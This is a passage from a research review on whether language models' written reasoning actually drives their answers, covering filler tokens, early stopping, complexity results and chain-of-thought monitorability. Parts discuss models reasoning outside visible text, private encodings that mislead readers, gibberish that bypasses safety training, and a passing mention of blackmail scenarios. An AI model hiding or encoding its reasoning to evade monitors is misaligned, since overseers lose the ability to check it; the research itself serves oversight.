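If the text written after the answer settles doesn't affect that answer, stopping there should not reduce accuracy. Both groups tested this by training a probe to detect when the answer had settled, then ending the reasoning at that point. Boppana and colleagues report using up to 80% fewer tokens on recall questions and 30% fewer on science questions, with similar accuracy. At particular settings, R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy while skipping 68% of its text on the recall questions and 50% on the science questions.

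Scalena and colleagues' probe let GPT-OSS 20B keep 89% of its accuracy on MATH-500 while skipping 39% of the text, or 98% while skipping 26%. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% even though the model skipped only 6% of its text. The probe presumably stopped some runs before the boundary, so this loss is better evidence of the probe's errors than of the later text's importance.

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning and looked for the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. This point came before 54% of the reasoning on hard problems and 64% on a more varied set. Stopping there would have changed no answers, by definition, but the point can be identified only in hindsight. A rule that stopped as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the hard problems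 and 2.4 on the varied set, because the model had often held an answer for a long time and then revised it.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested more directly what later reasoning is worth. He let Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model, work on 387 questions, mostly school mathematics, until four forced answers in a row agreed. From exactly the same text, he then continued in several ways:

| What happened next | Accuracy (%) | Further reasoning (tokens) |
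|---|---|---|
| Return the agreed answer | 39.5 | 0 |
| End the reasoning and let the model write its answer freely | 49.4 | 0 |
| Continue reasoning as usual | 53.2 | 2,388 |
| Continue, but steer the model away from expressing doubt | 53.0 | 588 |

The first two rows differ by almost ten points, which shows how much a forced answer can understate what a model has worked out. Neither row includes further reasoning, but in the second the model could still work some things out while writing its answer. The 3.8-point gap between the second and third rows is therefore the fairer estimate of what the later reasoning added. The loss from stopping was larger, about seven points, on questions where the agreed answer was wrong. In the last row, a quarter of the later text did about as well as all of it, which suggests that most of it was dispensable, although the margin of error was roughly three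 points either way.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found gains of similar size by looking only at answers that models state in their text. It tested eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The reasoning after the first stated answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. When a model went over its work again, it confirmed its previous answer more than 90% of the time. It turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time in most cases.

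In most runs, then, the text written after the answer settles doesn't change the answer, but in a few it corrects a mistake. Writing this text therefore raises the model's score by a few points overall, even though it can have no effect in a particular run.

Training can remove much of this text. Lorup retrained Qwen3.5-9B mainly on its own shortest correct solutions. On 8,983 problems, the retrained model generated about a third fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before. On the two sets where he could locate where the answer settled, 86% of the saved reasoning had come after that point. But when he let both versions continue far beyond the usual limit, the retrained model solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems, so some of the lost reasoning had been useful.

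### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that how much of the reasoning is performative depends on task difficulty. Scalena and colleagues found instead that when the answer settles depends mainly on the model family, since Gemma's answers settled much earlier than GPT-OSS 20B's regardless of the questions.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. Boppana and colleagues' contrast relies on recall questions that a model can often answer immediately. Scalena and colleagues discarded every run in which the model was right without reasoning, which would remove most such cases. Without the easiest questions, difficulty can affect the results less. Each group's results are also mixed. GPT-OSS 20B's boundary moved by 25 percentage points from one set of questions to another, and the contrast between easy and hard questions was far stronger in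 R1 than in GPT-OSS 120B.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* gives some support to the view that when an answer settles depends mainly on the task. In nine models, its researchers checked at each step whether an internal signal for the right answer was present and whether the text had already stated that answer. The two checks agreed at 62% of steps on average. Among four models from different families, the researchers found no significant effect of the model but a large effect of the question set. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was 91% on a set of logic problems and 28% on a set of planning problems. But four models are too few to rule out an effect of family, and on one set of exam questions, agreement ranged from 13% for a Gemma model to 90% for Llama. Kang, Deng and colleagues also found that models stated their first answer later in the text on harder mathematics.

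How hard a question is for a model should determine how much it must write before it can answer, while the training of its model family may determine how long it continues afterwards. One of Lorup's results is consistent with this: the retraining that greatly shortened Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning saved only 1–4% of the tokens in Olmo-3-7B-Think, which comes from another developer and wrote much less to begin with.

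### Does "wait" mean doubt?

If a model writes "Wait" or "But" after its answer has settled, a reader may see doubt where there is none.

Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that begin with such words and found them about equally common before and after the boundary. For example, roughly 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" on both sides. They conclude that these words don't indicate whether a model is still changing its answer.

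Boppana and colleagues interpret the evidence the opposite way. Their monitor marked the steps at which a model backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered something. In 215 of R1's 522 runs on recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Those runs had 0.020 such steps per step of reasoning, compared with 0.045 in the other runs. They take this as a sign that the doubts were genuine. They write in their summary that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in runs with large shifts in the probe's confidence, which overstates a difference of about two to one.

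The two findings are compatible because they compare different things. Boppana and colleagues compared whole runs, while Scalena and colleagues compared the earlier and later parts of the same run. A model might express more doubt throughout a run on a question that is difficult for it, including after it has settled on an answer. The two groups also counted different things. Boppana and colleagues told their monitor to mark only genuine changes of course, while Scalena and colleagues counted words.

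Boppana and colleagues found mixed results within runs. On recall questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times. This did not hold on the science questions, and in GPT-OSS 120B the reconsideration sometimes seemed to come before the jump. The results also changed with the size of the window and of the jump.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, offer a way to combine the two views. They worked mainly with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output and, like Scalena and colleagues, found a sudden jump in the probability of the right answer. A "wait" before the jump usually revised or extended the reasoning, while a "wait" after it rechecked a decision the model had already made. At the start of a new paragraph, the model also gave "Wait" a higher average probability in runs that ended in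 a wrong answer (26%) than in runs that ended in a right one (15%). The word is therefore some evidence about whether a run will go wrong, but a single "wait" does not show whether the jump has already happened.

Vitenko's results suggest that a model keeps expressing doubt after its answer has settled because having an answer leads it to check. He used a system that describes a model's activations in words. Just before Qwen3-1.7B expressed doubt, about 60% of the descriptions mentioned an answer, compared with 23% before ordinary paragraphs. In 1,000 runs, when the model was forced to answer just before a paragraph of doubt, it was already right 43% of the time, and in 97% of those cases checking left the answer unchanged.

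That figure covers only checks on answers that were already right, which a good check should not change. Vitenko steered four Qwen3 models (1.7 to 235 billion parameters) away from expressing doubt, and their accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 points. Some of the checks may have been catching mistakes, but he could not rule out that the steering harmed the models in other ways.

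## Dots and irrelevant text in place of reasoning

The filler test replaces a model's written reasoning with meaningless text, such as dots, while keeping the extra computation that the added tokens allow. When Lanham and colleagues tried it with dots in 2023, the model's answers did not improve.

### Teaching a small model to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task on which dots ought to help. In their main task, 3SUM, the model sees a list of short strings of digits and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum:

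*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ + *x*ₖ = 0 (mod 10)

For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is "true" because the first digits of the last three strings add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

The task suits dots because a model can do most of the work in parallel. In one layer, it can add a different pair of strings at each dot. In the next, it can check at each dot whether another string brings that pair's sum to zero. At the final position, it then only has to check whether any dot had a match.

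The researchers trained a model with 34 million parameters from scratch on ten million examples. With lists of twelve strings, it scored 66%, close to guessing, when it had to answer immediately, and 100% when it had dots. With six strings, it could learn the task without dots. In a second task, the model counted pairs that add up to zero in a disguised list, and the filler was the list repeated with dots in between. Accuracy was 78.7% without filler, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written reasoning.

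The model learned to use dots only with special training. Half of its 3SUM examples showed the sums of all the pairs, and the other half had dots in their place. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, accuracy on lists of fourteen strings stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried written examples whose later steps depended on earlier results, as steps usually do when people work through a problem. Only one of nine models then did well with dots, and it did nearly as well without them. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots, but that nothing in the models' design ruled it out.

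### Newer models gain without special training

Several newer models do benefit from irrelevant text. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 fairly easy competition problems and made it answer immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Three hundred words of "lorem ipsum", the standard placeholder text, worked equally well. The same counting helped more on questions that require recalling one fact to find another. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on questions that link two facts, and from 18% to 34% on those that link three.

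Other models gain little or nothing. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested thirteen models with counting from 1 to 100, on arithmetic with five to seven operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. These are seven of them:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler (%) | Arithmetic, counting (%) | Multiplication, no filler (%) | Multiplication, counting (%) |
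|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers could not set in advance how its answers began, which may have biased the result.

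The effect of filler also depends on its type and on the task. Counting as filler did not help Qwen3-235B in this comparison, but every type of filler helped it count the variables in computer code. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to almost zero, because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones. Filler can therefore change how a model responds as well as give it room to compute.

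Filler is also a poor substitute for reasoning. When Greenblatt let Opus 4.5 reason for up to 12,000 tokens, it solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Counting closed only about an eighth of the accuracy gap between answering immediately and reasoning.

### What happens at the dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler made two large open models more accurate on small systems of equations. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler also raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, from 31% to 46% when the researchers suppressed its reasoning. Filler placed before the question did not help, as we would expect if the models use it to work on the question.

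Some questions asked for a sum, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The researchers read the activations at the dots with a "logit lens", which converts a middle layer's activations into words as if that layer were the last. The first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

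To test whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died. They copied the stored activations at 100 dots from the run on the first question into the run on the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both runs, so the difference came from what the model had computed at them.

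Computation over dots differs from written reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for a system of equations, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With dots, the earlier values appeared in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers, as they do when the model answers immediately, but spread over more positions. A dot, unlike a written number, cannot carry a result back to the first layer, which limits how many successive steps dots can support.

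Some gains from filler have a different cause. Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler in Qwen3-235B from receiving any information from the text before it. When the model multiplied numbers without first seeing worked examples, the filler still helped, even though the model could not have used the filler positions to work on the question. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention. A gain from filler is therefore not enough to show hidden reasoning, and experiments like the one that copied activations are also needed.

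### Records of the wrong maze

Dots are obviously meaningless, but text can look like reasoning and still be unrelated to the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained models to write such text. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) had the model find a path from a start cell to a goal in mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

A standard search method called A* can solve these mazes. It keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the cell *n* with the lowest value of:

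f(*n*) = g(*n*) + h(*n*)

Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is what the distance to the goal would be without walls. The researchers' program recorded each cell that A* added to its list or finished exploring, along with the cell's g and h. Unlike reasoning in ordinary language, this record has an exact meaning, so a second program could check every step.

The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, on 500,000 mazes each. One model saw only mazes and their correct paths. Others also saw the search record before each path. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of a different maze but still had its own correct path. The table shows how often the models found a path in new mazes of the type they had trained on:

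| Mazes | No record (%) | Correct records (%) | Records of other mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops, after reinforcement learning | – | 89.6 | 99.5 |
| Random walls | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls, after reinforcement learning | – | 89.1 | 98.5 |

The models trained on records from other mazes never wrote a valid record, but they found more paths than the models trained on correct records.

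Models trained on correct records also sometimes found a correct path after an invalid record. In mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths came after a valid record, and in mazes with random walls, 81.1% did. Reinforcement learning reduced the share for mazes with random walls to 43.4%, though it made the paths much more accurate. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, the model found only 16.2% of the paths, and about half of those came after an invalid record.

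These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem about whether the models used their records. A single error makes a whole record invalid, even one thousands of tokens long, and a model could still have used a mostly correct record to produce its path.

The shuffled records are stronger evidence, because their content could not have helped with the maze being solved. But it is unclear what they contributed. Like dots, they may have given the model extra positions for computation. Alternatively, learning to write search records may have taught the model something general about mazes. In that case, the record it wrote for a new maze could have played no part in its answer, even though training on records had been necessary. Deleting the record before the trained model gave its path would help to distinguish these explanations.

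Valmeekam and colleagues also tried shuffling only some of the records. Accuracy fell and then recovered as the shuffled share grew. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible reason is that a model can learn to ignore records that are always irrelevant, but not records that are sometimes useful.

The advantage of irrelevant records disappeared in a larger model. The researchers took Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on a large amount of text, and trained it on 50,000 mazes without loops. Whichever records it saw, it found at least 98% of the paths in new mazes of that type. On mazes with longer corridors, it found 99.3% with correct records, 78.2% with none and 76.6% with irrelevant ones. Correct records beat irrelevant ones on all five types of maze tested, and irrelevant records beat having none on only one type, by half a percentage point. Valmeekam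 and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, but the content of the records clearly mattered for Qwen3-8B.

### Shuffled words

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, asked which features of a finished piece of reasoning help a model that reads it. One model wrote reasoning for a question, and then a model (sometimes the same one) read it and answered. Before the second step, the researchers shuffled the sentences, the individual words, or short runs of neighboring words whose internal order they kept. They used eight combinations of writer and reader from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. In one combination, accuracy on a set of difficult exam questions was:

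| What the model read | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49.9 |
| All the words, shuffled | 69.6 |
| Runs of three words, shuffled | 78.3 |
| Whole sentences, shuffled | 83.5 |
| The original reasoning | 84.2 |

The shuffled words alone supplied 57% of the benefit of the original reasoning, and runs of three words supplied 83%. Wang and Wei's own measure starts from the shuffled words and calculates how much of the remaining gap to shuffled sentences a given run length closes:

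share recovered = (accuracy with runs − accuracy with shuffled words) / (accuracy with shuffled sentences − accuracy with shuffled words)

Runs of three words recovered (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6), or 63%, of the gap. On these questions, runs of two or three words recovered at least half of the gap in all eight combinations. On hard mathematics, four of the eight needed runs of five words to recover that much.

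Wang and Wei conclude that the benefit comes mainly from individual words and the words close to them, and much less from the order of the steps. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference, so the models were not just copying it. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, which suggests that extra token positions alone did little for these models.

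However, the models were only reading finished text, as in *The Last Word Often Wins*. The order of the steps could be unimportant once they are all on the page but essential while a model is writing, because it may need "a half" before it can work out "two hours".

### Needing the text but not its meaning

If dots did as well as written reasoning on some question, the meaning of the words would be epiphenomenal in the steam-whistle sense, like the cross-section of Dennett's gear lever. The text itself would still have a function, since the answer would change without it. The number of positions would matter, as the lever's length does.

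The form of the filler matters somewhat even when its meaning does not. In one of Brauer and colleagues' tests, counting in a scrambled order raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy by about ten points less than ordinary counting did.

As with dots, a model could need words or numbers for something other than their apparent meaning. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. This person might write in a private code. Their example uses the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader would take these numbers for mistakes, but the program needs all of them to calculate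 the next one.

Dots could not replace such a code, because the program needs the information in it. The rewording test can help detect such codes, though Lanham and colleagues found no sign of one in their model.

### Mumbling or reasoning

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that a model's written reasoning is like mumbling to jog your memory, in that the particular words matter little, although related words may work better. He thinks models mostly perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and that the intermediate text makes them more likely to retrieve something useful.

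In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to reading a model's reasoning text as an account of how it reached its answer, though they do not deny that the text improves answers. They point out that training usually rewards only the answer, so nothing guarantees that the text means what it appears to mean. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its developers added training to make the text more readable. Kambhampati and colleagues add that strings of gibberish can make a model ignore its safety training, so text can strongly influence a model without meaning anything to a person.

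Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of this criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that a well-known critical study by Apple was wrong because its results came from a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete. He said models since GPT-5.5 do not have this problem. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, which Bubeck explained by saying "the model is reasoning like a human would". It is hard to see how a model could solve an open problem by retrieving a known solution, and we may learn little about such a model by studying one trained only on mazes.

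However, Bubeck's examples do not answer Kambhampati's main point. The Apple study was about models failing at puzzles, while in the maze experiments models wrote irrelevant text and still succeeded. A correct proof shows that a model can solve the problem, but not what the model's written steps contributed.

Other experiments give Bubeck better support. Lorem ipsum did not help Opus 4.5 nearly as much as its own reasoning did, which suggests that the words matter. Related words might help a model recall information better than dummy Latin does, but this does not explain why the larger models' answers followed the altered arrangements in Xin's box problems. Those models used the information in the text. This is still a weaker claim than Bubeck's, because a model can use that information without reasoning as people do.

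The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest ones. Two findings in this section have already failed to carry over to larger models: that models need special training before dots help them, and that training on irrelevant maze records gives them an advantage. But the first change does not support Bubeck's position. If large models can use dots without special training, they are more likely to do some of their work outside the words they write, even when those words are sensible.

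Experiments on the newest models' reasoning could help settle the dispute, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning, so outside researchers have little access to it. Bubeck invited people to read the reasoning behind the unit distance proof, but OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model.

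## Problems a model cannot solve without writing

The backup-route objection applies only to questions that a model can answer without its text, because the model may still use the text when it is there. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing, but solves it after writing, the writing must have contributed something. The strongest argument that written reasoning helps produce a model's answers is that such problems exist, and that the way language models are built makes them unavoidable.

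### A rule applied ten times

In one problem, a rule triples a number from 0 to 99, adds one, and keeps the last two digits. The task is to start from 5 and find the number after ten applications. The first gives 16, the second gives 49, and the third gives 48, because 3 × 49 + 1 is 148.

A model that writes down each value only has to do one small calculation at a time. Once it has written 48, that number enters the first layer as input, and the model can use all its layers for the next application.

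Without writing, the model has to complete all ten applications in a single pass through its layers, because a result can return to the first layer only through the text. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence. If each application took four layers, a model with 48 layers could do at most twelve in a row.

Now suppose an experimenter changes the fourth value from 45 to 46 and lets the model continue:

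| Application | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 49 | 48 | 45 | 36 | 09 | 28 | 85 | 56 | 69 |
| Fourth value changed | 16 | 49 | 48 | 46 | 39 | 18 | 55 | 66 | 99 | 98 |

Each value depends only on the one before it, and because 3 and 100 have no common factor, two different numbers never give the same result under this rule. The error therefore changes every later line. A model that works from its text must answer 98. If it answers 69, it either reached the answer another way or corrected the 46, which does not follow from 48.

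But this problem has a shortcut. Applying the rule twice is the same as multiplying by 9 and adding 4, and applying it ten times is the same as multiplying by 49 and adding 24. A model that knew this could reach the answer in a single step, since 49 × 5 + 24 is 269, whose last two digits are 69. A problem stated as many steps can sometimes be solved in fewer, so the argument works only for problems that have no such shortcut.

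### What Merrill and Sabharwal proved

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, the layered design described at the start. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit of simple gates can solve with the same number of layers however long the input is, though the layers may grow wider. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning in this class.

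Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what writing adds. Let *n* be the length of the input and *t*(*n*) the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. Their main theorem is:

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*))

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. The right side is the set that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) tokens. Each written token thus lets the transformer do one more step of ordinary computation.

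They also proved limits on how much writing can help. If the amount of writing grows only with the logarithm of the input length, it adds little to what transformers can solve. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, such as *n*² or *n*³, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

The simplest part of the proof, which resembles the ten written values, concerns a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. The transformer writes the machine's current state as a token. At the next position it looks up that state and the next input symbol, works out the new state, and writes it. To simulate a full Turing machine, it writes each change to the machine's memory and reconstructs the current contents from those changes.

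The theorem assumes that the transformer's internal numbers have limited precision, which grows only slowly with the length of the text. It also assumes an idealized form of attention, in which each attention unit gives equal weight to the positions it selects and no weight to the others. A position cannot attend to itself, and the network uses a slightly generalized form of a standard step that rescales activations. The conclusion that writing adds new abilities also depends on unproved but widely accepted conjectures in complexity theory, such as the conjecture that circuits of fixed depth cannot simulate every machine of the simple kind just described.

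Merrill and Sabharwal point out that they proved what a transformer can do, not what one will learn to do in training. The limit on answering immediately also concerns inputs of ever greater length, so a particular model might still handle every problem of the size people actually give it.

### Measuring the limit

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on a problem without a shortcut. One can picture it with a twenty-sided die, which fits the same space in 60 orientations. The model reads a list of rotations and must name the final orientation. Under the usual conjectures, once the list is long enough, no circuit of fixed depth can do better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

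They call the best accuracy that such a circuit can reach the task's "ceiling". Their first theorem covers both the removal test and the filler test. If an experimenter replaces the text with something that does not depend on what it said, then:

accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the text − ceiling

He and colleagues trained small transformers to write out each orientation, and these models solved lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When the researchers replaced the text with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, no better than guessing. So these models' success depended entirely on the content of the text, not on the extra computation that filler also allows.

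Models trained to track the orientation without writing could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight, however long the list was, so more layers raise the limit but do not remove it. These limits are far higher than one rotation per layer. A model may be able to merge neighboring rotations in parallel and then merge the results, just as two applications of the tripling rule merge into one.

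The results from larger models are harder to explain. When Qwen3-32B could reason in writing, it named the right orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler or no text, it was never right more than 3% of the time. The theory doesn't explain why a large model should fail at four rotations when a specially trained two-layer model can follow eight, though He and colleagues present the results as confirmation of it. The Qwen3 models also did equally badly without text on versions of the task that a circuit of fixed depth can solve perfectly. They probably failed because they lacked training on this kind of problem. In practice, a model may therefore need to write even on problems well below the theoretical limit.

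The same seems to hold for questions that link several facts. *Omanic* (2026) reports that models answering such questions without writing were right only about 60% of the time, even when they had learned every fact involved.

On competition mathematics, replacing the text with filler lowered the scores of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on the harder AIME 2024. Nobody knows the best a transformer could do on these problems without writing, so the drops show the limits of these models, not of all transformers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) predicted in advance that writing would help a great deal on mathematics that takes many successive steps, and found this in all three models and both sets of problems it tested.

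The other two theorems by He and colleagues treat writing the text and reading it separately. The first implies that if a model scores above the ceiling, no computation of fixed depth can even approximately produce texts like the ones it writes, so the model's steps must build on one another. The second implies that once the text is complete, a single pass is enough to get the answer from it. This helps explain why shuffling sentences did so little harm in Wang and Wei's experiments, where it lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by at most 4.5 points.

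### How far current models get without writing

As models improve, they can solve harder problems without writing. The UK AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong contest students about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. Institute researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

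The minutes estimate how difficult a problem is for people, and they cannot be converted into a number of successive steps. A student may spend half an hour looking for an idea that a model recalls at once, and then need only a few lines of working. Astra's result is therefore compatible with a fixed limit on successive steps. But it means that a removal test on an older model can be a poor guide to whether a newer one needs its written reasoning for the same problem.

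One reason for the change is that models have become better at predicting text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) report that models with lower perplexity after their initial training reason better without writing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

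The OpenAI researchers also found that some changes to a model's design have the same effect. draganover notes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers several times before producing each word. This allows more successive steps without any writing. The theorems of He and colleagues imply that a fixed number of loops would raise the limit but not remove it. If the number of loops could grow with the problem, looping could replace the text entirely. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers already think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

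*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to compare model designs before testing them. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret. The Google DeepMind researchers calculated upper bounds for their company's Gemma 3 models and found that mixture-of-experts models probably have less of this depth than models that use the whole network for every input. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that a standard transformer's opaque serial depth is proportional to its number of layers if we count written reasoning as interpretable and activations as not. The measure therefore depends on the assumption that people can understand the written reasoning.

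### Required and habitual writing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a model might reason in writing. Some tasks it cannot complete without writing, while on others it tends to write even though it could manage without. This difference affects when people can catch misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning, because a model that writes only out of habit might stop, whereas one that needs to write must put at least some of its reasoning where others can see it.

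The same distinction helps decide whether text is idle. If a model has to write to solve a problem, and filler does not help, the text's content must contribute to the answer. When a model writes from habit, the text could be idle or active, and finding out which takes further tests. A strong model probably writes from habit on the tank problem. Korbak and colleagues add that the usual tests of written reasoning do not separate the two cases, and that most of them use simple question answering. This may partly explain why results on school science and competition mathematics look so different.

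Whether a model needs to write depends on the model as well as the task. Without writing, the earlier models in the institute's test could not have solved a problem that takes a contest student 20 minutes, but Astra may be able to. If Astra still writes a page before answering, that page could look just like the one an earlier model needed.

### Which sentences change the outcome

Even on a problem that requires writing, the model may not need every sentence it writes. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that make the most difference. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and chose ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences.

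The researchers first tried forcing the model to answer after every sentence, as Lanham and colleagues had done. By this measure, calculations mattered most. But this method, like Zhao and colleagues' score, can miss the importance of early steps.

They therefore had the model write the rest of its reasoning again, 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. From the second group they kept only the runs in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning, as judged by a separate program that compares sentences. They then compared how often each final answer occurred:

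importance = the sum over all answers of P(answer without the sentence) × log [P(answer without the sentence) / P(answer with the sentence)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of runs and "20" in 20% when the sentence is included, but "19" in 30% and "20" in 70% when it is not. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58 using natural logarithms. The importance would be zero if including the sentence did not change these percentages.

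By this measure, the most important sentences were those in which the model planned or expressed uncertainty, including when it went back on an earlier idea. Recalled facts and calculations scored lower. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model, also trained on R1's output, showed a similar pattern.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. From the sixth sentence to the twelfth, the regenerated runs were right less and less often. In the thirteenth, the model proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of right answers rose sharply. The two methods later gave different results, so the model checked its arithmetic and found the mistake about the leading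 zero. Forcing an answer at the thirteenth sentence would have missed that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

Scalena and colleagues used forced answers to locate the commitment boundary, the sentence at which the model's confidence jumps. That sentence may only complete a calculation that an earlier plan had made almost inevitable.

Regenerating has another advantage over planting errors. The model might have written each replacement itself at that point, so it is not reacting to an unfamiliar phrase or an obvious slip. The later sentences can also change, so the comparison includes effects that reach the answer only through them. The same researchers' later experiments with blackmail scenarios, described above, showed how much this can matter.

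A sentence with a low score can still affect the answer, however. In the tripling problem, a competent model that regenerated its fourth line would write 45 again almost every time, which leaves few alternatives to compare. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the score becomes unreliable in such cases. Yet changing 45 to 46 changes the answer. Regeneration is good at finding points where the reasoning could have gone another way, but less good at finding lines that simply carry information forward. The backup-route objection also applies to single sentences.

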